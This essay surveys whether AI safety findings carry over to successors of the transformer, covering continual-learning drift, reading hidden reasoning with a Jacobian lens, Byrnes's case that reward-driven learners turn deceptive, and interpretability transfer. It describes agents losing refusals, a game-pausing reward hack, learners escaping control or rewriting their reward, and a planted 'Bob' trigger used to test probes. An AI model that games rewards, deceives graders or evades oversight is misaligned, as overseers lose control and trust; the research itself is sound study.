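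Safety training currently has the advantage that little changes the model afterward. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning would remove this advantage and describes three ways a system's goals might then change. The system could generalize from new experience in directions its developers can't control, it could reflect on its goals and revise them, or its values could spread to other copies through a shared memory. The fine-tuning experiments are mainly relevant to uncontrolled generalization.

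However, lasting memory doesn't require a new architecture. Many "self-evolving" agents keep their parameters frozen and save lessons as text that the model reads later. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) explains that they do this because retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and fine-tuning it on a few recent conversations erodes its general abilities.

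These agents can drift too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B accumulated strategies from past tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though the model itself had not changed. People can open the agent's notes and delete a bad one, but they can't do that with a lesson spread across billions of parameters. This may be the main way a continually learning architecture would make the existing problem worse.

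Developers could guard against drift by saving copies of the system, retesting it on a schedule and returning to an earlier copy if it got worse. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* argues for testing how a system changes over a long run of experience, partly because a change in one tendency can affect another that seems unrelated. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes training a model's character so firmly that even direct fine-tuning could not easily override it. These measures would slow or catch drift, but they would also limit what the system could learn from its users.

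### Reasoning that people can read

Developers can check a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of deception or error, but a latent-reasoning model writes down less of its reasoning. Pathway's Stamirowska told Lorica that putting thoughts into words is not the optimal way to reason. If she is right, competition will push developers away from the form of reasoning that is easiest to inspect.

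Written reasoning is an imperfect guide in any case. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, mention an earlier finding that a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer. Researchers therefore also try to read a model's internal vectors directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a tool called the Jacobian lens:

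J = average of ∂h_t/∂h_v

h_v is the vector at one layer and h_t the vector at a later one. Each entry of the matrix J is the average effect, over many texts, of a small change in one number of h_v on one number of h_t. Multiplying a layer's current vector by J and converting the result into tokens gives the words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. When the team gave Claude fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud", which did not always appear in the answer.

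*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applies the lens to two looped transformers. Ouro runs a stack of 48 layers four times, and Huginn repeats a block of four layers 16 times. When Ouro processed the start of a sentence about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens showed only words like "footwear" in the first loop. By the second loop it showed "Italy", a word that was not in the prompt.

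Researchers first aimed the lens at the end of the whole computation, as they would with an ordinary transformer, and it showed punctuation for Ouro's first three loops. The information was there, but the lens couldn't carry it across the boundary between loops. The method worked only after they fitted a separate lens for each loop. A company that moved its monitoring software to a looped model without checking that it still worked could easily conclude, wrongly, that the early loops contained no meaningful information.

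Editing the models' internal concepts also worked differently. Ouro rebuilds its intermediate conclusions in every loop, so to erase a concept the researchers had to remove it from all the remaining loops. In Huginn, edits worked only within about two repetitions of the lens's target. Huginn named concepts it had computed itself 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts it never named one that the researchers had inserted.

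Training can make hidden reasoning easier to read. Ouro was trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, so its hidden state is easy to decode at those points. After the third loop, its prediction matches the final one for 92% of tokens. A developer could train a larger latent-reasoning model the same way. But both models are small, and finding "Italy" in a riddle is much easier than following a plan through thousands of hidden steps. Wang and Reid also cite an earlier study that found little evidence of an interpretable chain of thought in Huginn's states.

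### Where motives come from

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that a brain-like learner would have much more dangerous motives than today's LLMs. He starts with imitation, arguing that pretraining turns observations of what people write directly into behavior, but that people don't learn this way. For example, someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they want some.

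Byrnes attributes 99% of an LLM's skilled behavior to imitation and illustrates this with guesses about how likely a model is to produce a hard mathematical proof at each stage of training. The guessed probability is 10^-50 for an untrained network, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. By these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises, or 95%, though the later stages still make success 300 times as likely.

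Models pretrained on human writing pick up human habits and desires along with the behavior they imitate, and kindness in human writing usually isn't a cover for betrayal. Pretraining also produces rude and incoherent behavior, which training on human feedback mostly removes. But that training can't distinguish real kindness from kindness the model would drop as soon as it could gain by doing so, because the two look the same to graders. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success however the model achieves it, so Byrnes expects it to favor deception over time.

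A brain-like learner would not begin with this human material. Its desires would come from its reward function, the code that scores its behavior, which can have unintended consequences. A program rewarded for playing Tetris well paused the game forever to avoid losing. An AI punished for lying might learn only to avoid getting caught. A brain-like learner would also judge plans by its own learned estimate of the reward. Experience would correct most errors in that estimate, but the correction would come too late if the learner had already escaped its developers' control or rewritten the reward function.

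In Byrnes's account, people are also reward-driven learners, and most of them care about others. He thinks the genome produces this concern with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, which researchers have not yet worked out. He therefore thinks a brain-like AI could be kind, but would not be by default.

Greenblatt replied in the comments that training on human feedback, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI should all transfer from LLMs to a system like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns by planning and reward. Byrnes considers MuZero closer to the paradigm he expects. Greenblatt expects developers to combine such a system with LLMs, in which case imitation would also continue to shape it. Byrnes answered that human feedback works on LLMs because it only nudges existing behavior. If an LLM optimizes too hard for high scores from a trained grader,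 it finds flaws in the grader and starts printing nonsense, which is harmless, but a more capable learner that did the same would still be competent.

Byrnes extends the argument to LLMs in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years and asks whether they could invent new sciences, as humanity did. To do this, they would need some test of which new ideas to keep. He argues that what they learned from this test would eventually outweigh what they had learned from human text, and that their human-like kindness would fade.

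One commenter suggested continuing to train the models' character throughout, so that this training always keeps some influence, and thought it more than 50% likely that such AIs would stay nice. The commenter added that a system's existing values affect how it interprets new experience, which can strengthen those values. That seems reasonable, and Byrnes's inference from testing ideas to pursuing a goal ruthlessly is not conclusive. Scientists often discard failed ideas without becoming ruthless, though Byrnes would attribute this to their social instincts. No experiment has run long enough to show whether an AI's values would survive this kind of learning.

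Byrnes's argument depends on what a system learns from and hardly at all on the network's architecture. A recurrent network trained to predict human text will imitate people, while a transformer trained only on reward will not. A hybrid such as Kimi K3 therefore gives no new reason to worry about a system's motives, but adding much more reinforcement learning to an ordinary transformer does, if Byrnes is right.

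### Possible consciousness

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used leading scientific theories of consciousness to compile a list of "indicator properties" that researchers could look for in AI systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they assumed functionalism as a working hypothesis, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. On rival views that require living neural tissue, no new architecture running on computer chips would make a system conscious. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that Butlin and his colleagues found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems but thought developers could probably build most of the indicators with current methods.

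Architecture matters most for theories of consciousness that require feedback loops. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers observed that nearly all LLMs lacked such loops, so if these theories are correct, LLMs seem to have the wrong architecture for consciousness. But he also noted that some forms of consciousness may not need feedback or memory, and that some language models, such as LSTMs, are recurrent.

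Another influential theory holds that the brain's specialized processes compete for a small "global workspace", and that people are conscious of whatever enters it because the rest of the brain can then use it. The Anthropic team reported in 2026 that something similar had formed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training. The vectors found by the Jacobian lens account for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, but flexible reasoning depends on them. When the team replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but kept writing in Spanish.

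Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call this a landmark. They also note that, unlike the human workspace, Claude's operates without a body, lasting memory of its conversations or much activity that sustains itself without input. They accept that successive layers may partly substitute for feedback over time, and that each token Claude writes returns to it as input. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly treats the workspace as a partial answer to doubts about the transformer architecture, because having a workspace doesn't establish that the model has the feedback several theories require.

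A successor with feedback loops and lasting memory could remove two of these differences, but loops alone may not be enough. Wang and Reid replaced one word of Huginn's input partway through its 16 repetitions, and the answer switched to fit the new input in all 30 tests, even when they made the change at the twelfth repetition. Huginn was recomputing its conclusions from the input each time and retained the old ones for only about two repetitions. According to the theory, the brain's workspace keeps its contents active by itself.

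Huginn does show sudden transitions between states, another feature the theory predicts. *The Ignition Index* (2026) found these transitions to be 2.12 times as steep across Huginn's repetitions as across its layers, but cautions that a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. The software around a model may also matter. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that if the workspace theory is right, language agents are either already conscious or developers could easily make them so. A new architecture could thus strengthen the case for consciousness under some theories, but not all theories clearly rule out the transformer.

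### How alike different designs turn out to be

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on the same statistical picture of the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that this should happen across different architectures and training data, and even between text and image models. If the hypothesis is right, a successor to the transformer would organize its knowledge much as the transformer does.

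Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks wider or deeper can raise the usual similarity scores even when the networks have not become more alike. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that random matching would produce, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed about which items are close neighbors. Two models might both place "cello" next to "violin" while disagreeing about how close they are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar representations don't show that models have found a single underlying reality. A successor could share the transformer's concepts even if the two had not found such a reality.

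One direct comparison supports convergence between architectures less than it appears to. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) broke the internal vectors of a small Mamba model and a small transformer into thousands of features. They matched each Mamba feature with the transformer feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens, and report that 99.98% of the features aligned strongly.

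The study's measure divides the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. The best match scored 0.41 out of 1, and the study counted anything above 0.35 as strong. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33. These matches are weak evidence that the two models share concepts, because there were 32,768 transformer features to choose from and no estimate of the scores expected by chance.

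Similar representations also don't guarantee similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.875 between language models in the layers before they settle on an answer, but only 0.274 in the layers after. Gröger and colleagues criticize this measure, so the higher figure may be inflated. The study also found that even a small change in attention can matter. Interfering with the most influential head flipped 43% to 63% of answers in models with the original kind of attention, compared with 20% in models whose heads share keys and values.

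### Whether existing tools work on other designs

A shared set of concepts would help safety researchers only if they could find it with their tools. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three tools on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV. One tool, steering, computes the average difference between a model's vectors when it shows a behavior and when it doesn't, then adds a multiple of that difference while the model runs. Among models of about 3 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a comparable transformer. It had little effect on flattery or on refusing requests. Another tool, which reads a model's provisional prediction at each layer, worked much as it does on transformers.

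The most useful test for safety checked whether a probe could find knowledge that a model's answers hid. The team fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt and correctly when "Alice" appeared. They then trained a simple probe on only the Alice prompts to read the right answer from Mamba's vectors. The probe usually still found the right answer on the Bob prompts, even though Mamba's output was wrong. These results are encouraging, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and a probe that detects a falsehood planted by researchers may miss one that a stronger model has learned to conceal.

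Designs that differ more from the transformer need larger changes to interpretability tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that many studies judge a model by the next token it is about to write, such as "yes" or "no" in reply to a harmful request. A text diffusion model has no single next token to examine.

Developers can also convert an existing model to a new architecture by keeping many of its parameters, replacing some components and training the result further. Qwen3.5-35B kept its general abilities after its conversion to Mobius, which is consistent with much of its original knowledge surviving. But its chains of thought became shorter, leaving people less reasoning to inspect. The extra training is a good reason to repeat the safety tests, because much smaller amounts of fine-tuning have weakened safety training in other models.

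### Which findings would carry over

A successor that learned to predict the same text would probably share many of the transformer's concepts and imitate the same people. One that learned mainly from reward, or kept learning from its users, would have less in common with today's models, whatever its architecture. The table gives a judgment for each case, based on the evidence above and the earlier proofs about hallucination.

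| Finding about today's models | Successor that predicts the same text | Successor that learns from reward or in use |
|---|---|---|
| They imitate human behavior | Should carry over | Doubtful if little imitation remains |
| They invent facts that follow no pattern | Carries over if its probabilities match the text | Depends on what its training rewards |
| Researchers can read concepts from their vectors | Probably, with refitted tools | Needs fresh tests |
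| Removing a concept changes their answers | Needs fresh tests, as Ouro and Huginn show | Needs fresh tests |
| Further training can weaken their safety | Probably carries over | Probably, with the risk continuing after release |
| They refuse most harmful requests | Needs fresh tests before release | Needs repeated tests during use |

Researchers would have to check their tools before trusting the fresh tests, because a tool that fails may seem to show that nothing is wrong. The experiment with Alice and Bob shows how they could do this. They can train a copy of the new system to hide something they already know, and rely on a tool only if it finds what the copy is hiding.
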